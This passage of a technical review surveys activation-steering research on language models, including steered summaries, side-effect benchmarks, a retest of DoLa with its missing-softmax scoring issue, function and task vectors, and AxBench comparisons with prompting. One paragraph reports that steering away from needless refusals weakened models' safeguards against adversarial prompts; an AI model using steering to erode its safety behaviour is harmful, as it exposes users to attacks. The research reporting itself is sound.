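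In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built vectors directly from written responses, which removes one possible reason for poor transfer. They tested whether d′, the separation measure from Braun et al., could identify good layers without a full search. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best achievable gain in multiple choice, and 90% to 100% in free text, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector. For individual inputs, an activation's position along the steering direction predicted success on multiple-choice questions in well-separated datasets, but its predictions were inconsistent in free text. Multiple-choice results may therefore be reasonable for choosing which layers to steer but poor for predicting which free-text replies will change.

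### Steered summaries

Summarising is a stricter test because the model has to write several sentences and stay faithful to a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed vectors as in CAA, from 100 contrast pairs for sentiment, readability and toxicity, and 49 for each topic. They scored the summaries with automatic measures, usually 250 per setting.

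The table gives average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has about 1 billion weights. A lower reading grade means simpler text, and the encouraging prompt and positive steering strengths are both meant to make the text simpler.

| Property | Strength −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt, no steering | Encouraging prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
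| Topic (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 13.72 | 15.15 | 12.58 | 10.35 | 10.24 | 11.10 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability across datasets and model sizes, but it did not reliably produce coherent toxic summaries. Toxicity scores typically rose only at high steering strengths, where the text broke down into repeated words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Steering away from toxicity had no measurable effect because the unsteered summaries contained almost none.

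The team says steering at strength 1 matches or exceeds prompting on topic and sentiment. The table supports this for topic and for negative sentiment, but the encouraging prompt made summaries more positive than the vector did (0.27 against 0.20). At strength 2, the vector reached 0.79, well above the prompt's score, but strengths that high usually reduce quality.

To check their automatic measures, the researchers had GPT-5 mini judge 250 summaries at a range of steering strengths. The summaries became simpler as the strength rose from negative to positive, so they were presumably steered with the readability vector.

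| Strength | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Share of word pairs that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Values in the last column fall when a text repeats itself. Quality fell sharply between strengths 1 and 2. The threshold varied by property, with toxicity steering degrading the text at lower strengths than sentiment steering, and it was higher for larger models. A strength that preserves text quality with one vector may therefore ruin it with another.

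Fluent summaries can still be false. In a human evaluation of 25 news summaries per setting, the 1-billion-weight model contradicted its source 4 times without steering, 9 times when steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, and 10 times when steered towards negative sentiment. For an 8-billion-weight Llama, the counts were 1, 4 and 3. Readability steering added fewer errors, with counts of 5 and 7 in the smaller model and 1 and 2 in the larger. The samples are small, but none of the eight steered counts was below its baseline. Sentiment steering plausibly adds more errors because a cheerful summary of bad news may require different facts. For example, one unsteered summary reported that the airline Finnair had backtracked after criticism on social media, but when steered towards positive sentiment, the same model wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers.

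Prompting had little effect on text quality. It worked better in larger models, where it controlled the text about as strongly as steering did. Combining the two gave the strongest control. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a matching prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about ±0.5, which steering alone reached only at a strength of about 1.5. The prompt probably accounts for much of that difference. At the same high strength, the combination can damage the text more than steering alone, so its advantage is that a low strength is enough.

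The team also tried skipping the vector at tokens where the activation already lay beyond the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened control. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and likewise found that results depend on the property. Traits affecting the style and structure of a whole text were the easiest to steer, and unconventional or local styles were the hardest. Both trait expression and coherence declined as the researchers combined more vectors, up to four.

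### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can disturb more than text quality. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, use an expanded version of the SteeringControl benchmark to measure a wider range of effects. They steer towards one target, such as less hallucination or less bias, and measure changes across 18 datasets. The earlier version reported results for five steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the current one adds Gemma-2-2B to its main models. The five methods include CAA, removing a direction from the activations, and steering along the direction in which the activations vary most.

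They score success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. A rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so it scores 0.25. For side effects, which they call entanglement, they use the root mean square of the changes on all other datasets. Changes of +3, −4 and 0 percentage points give √((9 + 16 + 0)/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also means an unplanned improvement counts as much as an equally large harm.

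Reasoning barely changed, with average side effects below 2%. Social behaviours (such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands) and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Researchers usually check for side effects with tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these may be where side effects are least likely to appear. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, found that CAA hardly affected general knowledge.

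Side effects also differed between methods with the same target. In Llama, CAA and the largest-variation method both improved accuracy on questions that test for invented facts by roughly 50%. The largest-variation method also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, whereas CAA made it do so more often. A method that worked in one model did not always work in another. CAA reduced bias in Llama but slightly increased it in Gemma and Qwen.

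Siu and colleagues normally reject any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping this filter made steering more effective against hallucination but often more than doubled the side effects. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target cases gave a better trade-off for hallucination but worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts to distinguish from them.

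Some measured side effects may come from the answer format. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers up to 28% to the left and Llama's up to 25% to the right. But according to an appendix, Llama often gave none of the permitted answers to these questions, and its score changed more because of how it phrased its replies than because of its political views.

Even tests of general ability need a stated limit on how much accuracy may fall. Raj counted a steering setting as successful only if it clearly changed the behaviour on new questions and lost no more than a fixed amount of accuracy on three ability tests. Of the settings that used any steering, 37.5% passed with a limit of 1 percentage point, 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5. Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit, so some of the failures at 1 point may reflect sample size.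 If steering corrected 2.5% of 1,500 answers and made another 2.5% wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, and the setting could fail even though overall accuracy had not changed.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) proposed checking separately whether steering preserves general ability, whether it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour survives unusual or adversarial prompts. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks it reviewed, eight checked fluency or general ability, two checked related behaviour, and none checked the robustness of that behaviour.

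In their own test, they used five methods on four models to reduce needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a prop knife for a play. Steering a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an average activation difference raised its compliance with harmless requests from 68% to 100%. The methods mostly preserved general ability, although one trained vector cut Qwen's accuracy on a knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33. Related behaviour also looked mostly intact on ordinary prompts, but every method weakened the models' safeguards against adversarial prompts.

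### Matching the measure to the use

Logit differences on individual inputs are a good measure of whether a direction influences a choice. They detect a shift from 0.10 to 0.40 that the chosen answers would not show. Researchers should also report how much of the total probability the listed options receive, and describe the result as a change in preference between those options. If a program will act on the model's choice, the relevant figure is the share of final choices that change under the program's sampling settings.

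To show that steering changes a model's writing, researchers need to score complete texts and take several samples per prompt, because a large shift can be missed in a single sample. They also need to measure fluency, repetition and, where the text is based on a source, factual accuracy at the same steering strength as the effect. Otherwise a paper could report sentiment at strength 2 and fluency at strength 1, though no user would get both together.

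If the public will use a model, researchers also need to test related behaviours and adversarial prompts. They should use one fixed setting for all of these tests, since a user can't retune the vector for each conversation. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests control, preserved usefulness and robustness together, without retuning between scenarios.

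## DoLa, function vectors and task vectors retested on up to 36 models

Tan and colleagues found that CAA had a similar pattern of strong and weak results across the few models they compared. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, found three other methods much less consistent on new models. DoLa aims to make answers more factual by changing how a model chooses its next token. Function vectors and task vectors get a model to carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. The inventors of each method had tested it on at most seven models. On new ones, DoLa usually made no difference, and the vectors worked well for some combinations of model and task and poorly for others. The retest also drew attention to a scoring choice that had inflated one of DoLa's main results.

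### How DoLa contrasts two layers

*DoLa* (Decoding by Contrasting Layers; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds on the idea that a model's later layers add factual knowledge. In an example where the right answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington state, the probability of "Olympia" rises in the later layers, while "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, probably because it fits the grammar. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has risen. It changes only the final calculation of token probabilities, not the activations, so it is a looser kind of steering than adding a vector.

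To get probabilities from an unfinished computation, DoLa takes the activation at an earlier layer and applies the step that normally follows the last layer. Researchers call this the logit lens. Write q_N(x) for the probability of token x at the final layer and q_j(x) for its probability at layer j. DoLa then repeats four steps for every new token:

1. Among a set of candidate layers, find the layer M whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.
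2. Drop every token whose final probability is below τ times that of the most probable token. Chuang and colleagues set τ to 0.1. (Their symbol is α, which here stands for steering strength.)
3. Score each remaining token by F(x) = log(q_N(x) / q_M(x)).
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, p(x) = e^F(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^F over the remaining tokens.

Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.50, "Olympia" 0.40 and "Tacoma" 0.02, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. The cut-off is 0.05, so only the first two are kept. If layer M gave "Seattle" 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.05, the ratios are 1 and 8. Their sum, Z, is 9, so "Olympia" gets a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

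Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on the first Llama family, at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In free-text answers to TruthfulQA, it raised a combined score for truth and informativeness by 12 to 17 percentage points. It also improved results on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers a factual continuation of a text over false ones. Da Silva and colleagues write that the original results cover only Llama 1, but two appendices to the DoLa paper report results for other models. DoLa improved most scores for MPT-7B, a model from another developer, but made GPT-2 Medium worse, cutting its accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 41% to 22%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models like GPT-2 Medium don't know enough for their layers to differ usefully.

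### A missing softmax and a bonus for length

The disputed result comes from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version. The software scores each listed answer by summing its tokens' log-probabilities. MC1 is the share of questions on which the correct answer gets the highest score. MC2 is the share of the listed answers' combined probability that goes to the true answers. For this test alone, Chuang and colleagues skipped step 4 and summed the raw scores F.

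With the softmax, each token contributes log p = F − log Z to an answer's score. Without it, each token contributes F, so skipping the softmax adds log Z per token. A five-token answer gets this extra amount five times, and a two-token answer gets it twice. This favors long answers if Z is above 1 and short ones if Z is below 1.

Suppose a two-token answer has F = 1.5 at each token, a five-token answer has F = 0.8 at each, and log Z is always 2. The raw scores are 3.0 and 4.0, so the longer answer scores higher. With the softmax, the scores are 2 × (1.5 − 2) = −1.0 and 5 × (0.8 − 2) = −6.0, so the shorter answer scores higher.

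Z is usually above 1 if step 2 keeps many tokens. Because q_M is at most 1, each ratio q_N/q_M is at least q_N, so the ratios sum to at least 1 when no tokens are dropped. If step 2 keeps only one token, with probabilities of 0.90 at the final layer and 0.95 at layer M, then Z is 0.95 and the bonus becomes a small penalty. Da Silva and colleagues report that the raw scores in their tests were positive, which favored longer answers, and that the longest answer to several TruthfulQA questions is a true one.

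They then produced the same improvement without DoLa. They took Llama 7B's ordinary logits, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each and summed them without applying a softmax. MC2 rose from 0.41 to 0.62, the same as their figure for DoLa without the softmax. This method raised MC2 in all ten models they tested, although all it adds is a higher score for longer answers.

Chuang and colleagues disclose the omission in an appendix, where they explain that leaving out the softmax gave better scores and report both versions for Llama 7B. MC2 is 52.2% with the softmax and 63.8% without it, against 40.6% for the plain model. But their main table contains only the higher figure, and they don't discuss in the appendix why the omission helps. Readers of the main table would take the whole 23-point gain as a gain in truthfulness, although half of it disappears under standard scoring.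 MC1 barely changes (31.9% with the softmax, 32.2% without), so its gain over the plain model's 25.6% holds with either scoring method.

This problem does not affect the free-text results either, because the software picks the most probable token there and a softmax never changes which token is most probable. Da Silva and colleagues could not retest those results because the original scoring relied on customised GPT-3 models that OpenAI no longer offers.

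A newer version of the benchmark would shrink the bonus for long answers in the multiple-choice comparison. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) offer one true and one false answer per question. They chose this format to prevent a different shortcut, in which a model spots the odd one out among several paraphrased false answers, but they also kept the two answers similar in length where possible.

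### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues applied the softmax throughout. For each model they tried four ranges of candidate layers, then six values of τ, and reported the setting with the highest MC1. The first row below shows Chuang and colleagues' published result for comparison.

| Model | MC1, plain | MC1, DoLa | MC2, plain | MC2, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, no softmax | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
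| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

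Only Llama 7B and Pythia improved clearly. OLMo started from about the same level as those two and gained nothing, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. Results on FACTOR were similar. Llama 7B's accuracy rose from 58% to 63%, Pythia's fell from 51% to 48%, and the other eight models changed by at most one point. Two earlier teams, led by Katherine Tian and Rui Pan, also found little or no benefit from DoLa on fine-tuned models.

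Some individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Qwen 2 72B's MC2 fell from 0.63 to 0.46 at τ = 0.5, which Da Silva and colleagues selected because it gave the best MC1. At τ = 0.1, the value in the original paper, MC2 fell only to 0.60, and MC1 was just a point lower than at τ = 0.5. The method still didn't help, but whether it did serious harm depends on τ.

The match for Llama 7B also comes from different settings. Both teams report an MC2 of 0.52 with the softmax, but the retest got this with τ = 0, which drops no tokens. With τ = 0.1, the setting given in the original paper, the retest got 0.44. The two programs may therefore differ in some detail that neither paper describes.

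The retest has its own inconsistencies. Its main table lists Qwen 2 7B's plain MC2 as 0.58, but an appendix table lists it as 0.49. The appendix figure matches a DoLa result elsewhere in the paper to four decimal places, so it is probably a copying error. The discrepancy matters because DoLa's 0.51 is a loss from 0.58 but a gain from 0.49. The formula for step 2 also uses the earlier layer's probability where the original uses the final layer's, though the accompanying text describes the original rule.

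### Storing a task in a vector

Function vectors and task vectors come from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow". Both methods condense the examples into one vector and insert it into a prompt that has no examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For a task t, they ran the model on many prompts containing examples and averaged the output of each head k at the last token. Call this average a_k(t). To find out which heads carry the task, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured

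effect of head k = P(right answer, head k replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled prompt and 0.25 once the average is in place, the head's effect is 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over prompts and tasks, took the n heads with the highest averages and added up their outputs:

v(t) = sum of a_k(t) over the top n heads

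They used 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads and up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. They added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, using the usual rule h ← h + αv with α = 1.

When prompts contained no examples, the function vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures count only questions the model could answer correctly with ten examples, so they show roughly how much of the examples' benefit the vector preserved. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word [word], it usually means" with the opposite 68% of the time, up from almost never.

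Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler recipe that doesn't select heads. They gave the model some examples followed by a dummy question such as "Plum →" and copied the activation of the last arrow at one layer. Then they ran the model on the real question alone, "Corn →", and overwrote the arrow's activation at the same layer:

h ← v

The dummy question keeps information about the real question out of the vector. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer on separate development questions. Across seven models and 18 tasks with one-token answers, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10% to 20% when they had neither examples nor a vector. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed finding the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalisation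 task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

### Function vectors and task vectors on new models

Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation to and from English for four other languages. The models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The team divided each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples in the prompt by its accuracy with five examples. If a model gets 80% with five examples and 60% with the vector, the vector recovers 75% of the five-example accuracy.

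The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the best setting reached each level of recovery.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings fixed the strength at 1 and allowed two choices for the number of heads. The search covered eight strengths from 0.5 to 64, eight head counts from 2 to 1,024, and every layer. For task vectors, the layer was the only setting to search.

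Task vectors did better in large models and worked reasonably well in all seven with 13 billion weights or more. On average, extra training to follow instructions made function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Function vectors were especially weak at translating from English into other languages.

The task-vector row covers fewer models because Da Silva and colleagues left out the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families, which account for seven of the models listed in the paper. They excluded these families because the Hugging Face library had changed how it stores intermediate results and splits text into tokens. They did test function vectors on them, with decent results for OLMo 2 and mixed results for Gemma 2, whose 27-billion-parameter version did especially badly. Task vectors may also have worked on some of these models and failed on others, but the function-vector results aren't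 enough to infer that with any confidence.

The 90% level is stricter than the original claims. By Todd and colleagues' measure, average recovery was about 58% in GPT-J and 84% in Llama 2 70B, both below 90%. Hendel and colleagues' averages would mostly fall just short too. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed when its accuracy beats the accuracy without examples and comes close to the accuracy with them, but doesn't specify how close. A combination that fails at 90% may therefore still be consistent with the original papers. The 50% column is more damaging because, even after the search, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in 24% of combinations.

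The default settings also gave the vectors fewer heads than Todd and colleagues used in the larger models (at most 16 instead of 50 in Llama 2 13B), which probably lowered the results in the first row. The search raised the results in the second row, because it picked the best of about 2,000 settings and reported that setting's accuracy on the same 50 words used to pick it. If a model gets 80% with five examples, the vector has to get 36 of 50 words right to reach the 90% level. A setting with a true accuracy of 68% would do that by chance about one time in three, and trying many settings makes such a result more likely.

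Shih and colleagues' function vectors stopped working once shrunk to a natural length. A vector that works only when multiplied by 32 or 64 is useful for steering, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally represents the task this way.

### Were the assumptions wrong?

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that all three methods rest on flawed assumptions about how language models work, but their results support the narrower claim that these assumptions hold in some models and not others.

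Results on the models from the original studies are the best evidence for the narrower claim. In the retest, DoLa still improved Llama 7B, and task vectors still worked reasonably well in GPT-J across all the tasks. A faulty reimplementation is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on other models. The retest largely replicated the original findings on the original models but failed to extend them to new ones.

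Function vectors rest on the assumption that a small set of attention heads carries the task. In GPT-J, two heads were enough to get nearly the best result on the capital-cities task. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had no useful effect on the same task until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The assumption therefore seems to hold for GPT-J but not for Mistral. Alternatively, each task in Mistral may use a few heads of its own. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect over all tasks, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) does the same over 37 tasks. Such a ranking can put a head that matters greatly for one task below many that matter a little for all of them, so the vector would have to include many heads before it reached that one. Ranking the heads separately for each task and repeating the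 search would test this.

DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. Chuang and colleagues originally supported this with a test on Llama 7B, recording which layer differed most from the final one as the model read news text. It was the first layer for 76% of ordinary words but only 36% of names, and for most names it was a later layer. Da Silva and colleagues instead tracked the probabilities of true and false answers through the layers of several models. Both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer, which would mean that the earlier layers contribute little.

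That pattern can't be the whole explanation, because the paper describes Llama 7B and Pythia in the same terms, and those are the two models that DoLa improved. The method's arithmetic suggests another explanation. If layer M gives every token roughly the same probability, dividing by q_M changes almost nothing, and the softmax returns nearly the same probabilities as the final layer. This would account for models whose scores didn't change, such as Llama 3 8B, whose MC2 was 0.4884 both with and without DoLa. Measuring how flat the probabilities are at the layers DoLa selects would show whether this is right, and could also give users a quick way to tell in advance whether the method could work.

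A more thorough search seems unlikely to have fixed DoLa's failures, because Mistral's MC2 was 0.484 for all four ranges of layers and would probably be the same for others. For function vectors, the search raised the share of combinations at the 90% level from 20% to 52%, so the default settings caused many of the failures. Task vectors got the narrowest search. Every test overwrote one activation at one layer, while *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work that improved task vectors by combining activations from several layers and several arrows.

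Differences in training are the hardest explanation to check. Pythia and Llama 7B were trained on about 0.3 and 1 trillion tokens, the smallest amounts among the ten DoLa models for which the paper gives a figure. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion. But the amount of training data can't explain the late rise in answer probabilities on its own. OLMo's developers released copies of the model from different points in its training, and Da Silva and colleagues found the late rise after only 0.1 trillion tokens, less than Pythia's total. The copies from before and after OLMo's final training stage, which used higher-quality text, didn't differ noticeably.

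Da Silva and colleagues also compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, type of attention and other design features, and found nothing that separated the models that responded from those that didn't. The one oddity was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to imitate a larger model and gives its top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Because the models differ in many ways at once, a comparison like this can miss a real cause. They say they lacked the resources for controlled experiments and leave the question open, which fits poorly with their firmer statement about flawed assumptions.

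### Later claims and newer models

Chuang has continued to present DoLa as a working method. The abstract of Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), says that DoLa improves factuality without training or external knowledge. Chuang and colleagues' poster for *DoLa* says the method generalises to new models and tasks. The result for MPT-7B and the retest's result for Pythia on TruthfulQA give this some support, but the eight models that gained little or nothing are evidence against it as a general claim.

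The newest models date from late 2024, so the retest can't show how the methods perform on models from 2025 and 2026. Shih and colleagues' 2026 experiments add only a little evidence, because the partial recovery they found with function vectors covers one task in each of two models.

Testing DoLa on a current model will probably require adapting the code first. Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* supports only the first Llama family and includes its own copy of the Hugging Face library, version 4.28.1. An adapted version could easily differ from the original in the softmax, the token cut-off or the candidate layers. Running it on Llama 7B first would reveal such differences, because Chuang and colleagues' appendix gives the expected scores with and without the softmax.

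## Steering compared with prompting: AxBench and the replies

The retests so far mostly compared a steered model with the same model unsteered. But someone who wants a model to mention apple trees could also ask for that in the prompt, which takes one sentence and no access to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on hundreds of concepts. Prompting beat nearly every steering method, and SAE features did badly. Later papers narrowed the gap and in a few settings closed it, though some of the reported progress came from changes in how the methods were compared.

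### From an SAE feature to a steering vector

CAA needs new contrast pairs for every behaviour, whereas an SAE learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled text. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list a, and its decoder turns a back into an approximation of x:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the lists b so that x̂ stays close to x while most entries of a are zero. The function σ helps by replacing negative or very small values with zero. Each entry of a is a feature with its own column in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's value and adds the results, so a column can serve as a steering vector. If a feature's column is (0.6, 0, 0.8), raising the feature by 5 adds (3, 0, 4) to the activation.

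Features don't come with names, so an automated pipeline usually has a language model write a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it most. A researcher who wants to steer towards apple trees then looks for a description that mentions them. But the description covers what activates the feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output.

### How AxBench scored the methods

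Wu, Arora and colleagues tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, to use as target concepts. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o mini had written to include the concept, and half were the Gemma model's ordinary responses. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on the ordinary responses from the average on the concept responses, so it resembles CAA without matched pairs. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a steering prompt for each concept, which the team put before the user's request.

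Each steering method then answered 10 everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. The team used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five for the results. An LLM judge rated every output 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

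If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Suppose the concept is apple trees and the user asks for advice on a job interview. A fluent, useful reply that mentions an orchard in passing might get c = 1, i = 2 and f = 2, which gives 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. At a higher strength, the model might write fluently about apple trees but give no interview advice. Its ratings would be 2, 0 and 2, for a score of 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

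| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
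| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Directly trained vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

LoRA trains small additions to the weights. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations, but AxBench groups it with finetuning. ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduces, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Prompting isn't applied at a particular layer, so its scores differ within a model only because each layer has its own concept list.

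The lowest possible score above zero is 1, from three ratings of 1. The SAE's average of 0.191 therefore means that at most 19% of its outputs scored above zero, while prompting's average of 1.075 means that at least 54% did. Difference in means and the SAE, the two weakest of the well-known methods, were closer than their averages suggest. Difference in means beat the SAE on only 52% to 64% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

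AxBench takes its concepts from the SAEs' own feature lists, but this doesn't necessarily favour the SAEs. Prompting needs only the description, whereas SAE steering also needs the description to be right about the feature's effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues say the descriptions are often about single tokens and partly blame them for the SAEs' low scores. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in the training data. This raised average detection accuracy from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance), but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157, so a feature that responds to a concept is evidently not always good at producing it.

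### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed selecting features by what they do to the output. They apply the logit lens to a feature's column to find the 20 tokens it should promote. Then they strongly activate the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

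P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is the rise in P over the unsteered model. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is nearly the token's new probability. A feature that promotes "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A feature that responds to the word "primary" scored almost zero, and steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

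Arad and colleagues tested the filter on AxBench with Gemma-2-9B:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31 three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 appeared in the rerun, before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's higher score. With hundreds of concepts, chance differences between instructions should mostly average out. The judge also seems fairly stable, since *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists a prompting score of 1.054, close to AxBench's 1.075. Another possible cause is a difference in the intervention.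 Arad and colleagues describe raising the feature and then replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, whereas AxBench adds the feature's column to the original activation.

The best filtered scores are only 51% and 44% of prompting's. The paper also reports that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA (0.602), but against ReFT-r1 (0.630) it would be 86.7%.

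A bigger problem is that the filter discards concepts along with features. The 0.546 averages only the concepts that passed the filter, but prompting's 1.075 covers all 500. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that raising the minimum fluency and instruction ratings from 1.4 to 1.5 lifted one method's average gain from 96% to 119%, because concepts it had handled poorly dropped out. That paper therefore compares methods only on concepts that pass the filter for all of them.

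The output-score filter also did worse in a later test on a smaller model. *From Input to Output* (2026) used 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where unfiltered steering scored 0.140, close to AxBench's 0.151. It averaged the steering score over stricter and looser versions of each filter. A new filter, in which an LLM judge reads descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature does, scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. If both percentages use the same average, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

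Other evidence still supports selecting features by their effect on the model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how they changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average AxBench scores rose in all three models tested, with the smallest percentage gain in Gemma-2-9B. The approach seems sound, but the size of the benefit depends on the model and on how researchers measure a feature's effect.

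### Training a vector instead of averaging

Unlike difference in means, gradient descent tests what a vector does while computing it. The software adds a trial vector to the model's activations, measures the probability the steered model assigns to an example response, adjusts each number in the vector slightly to improve the result, and repeats.

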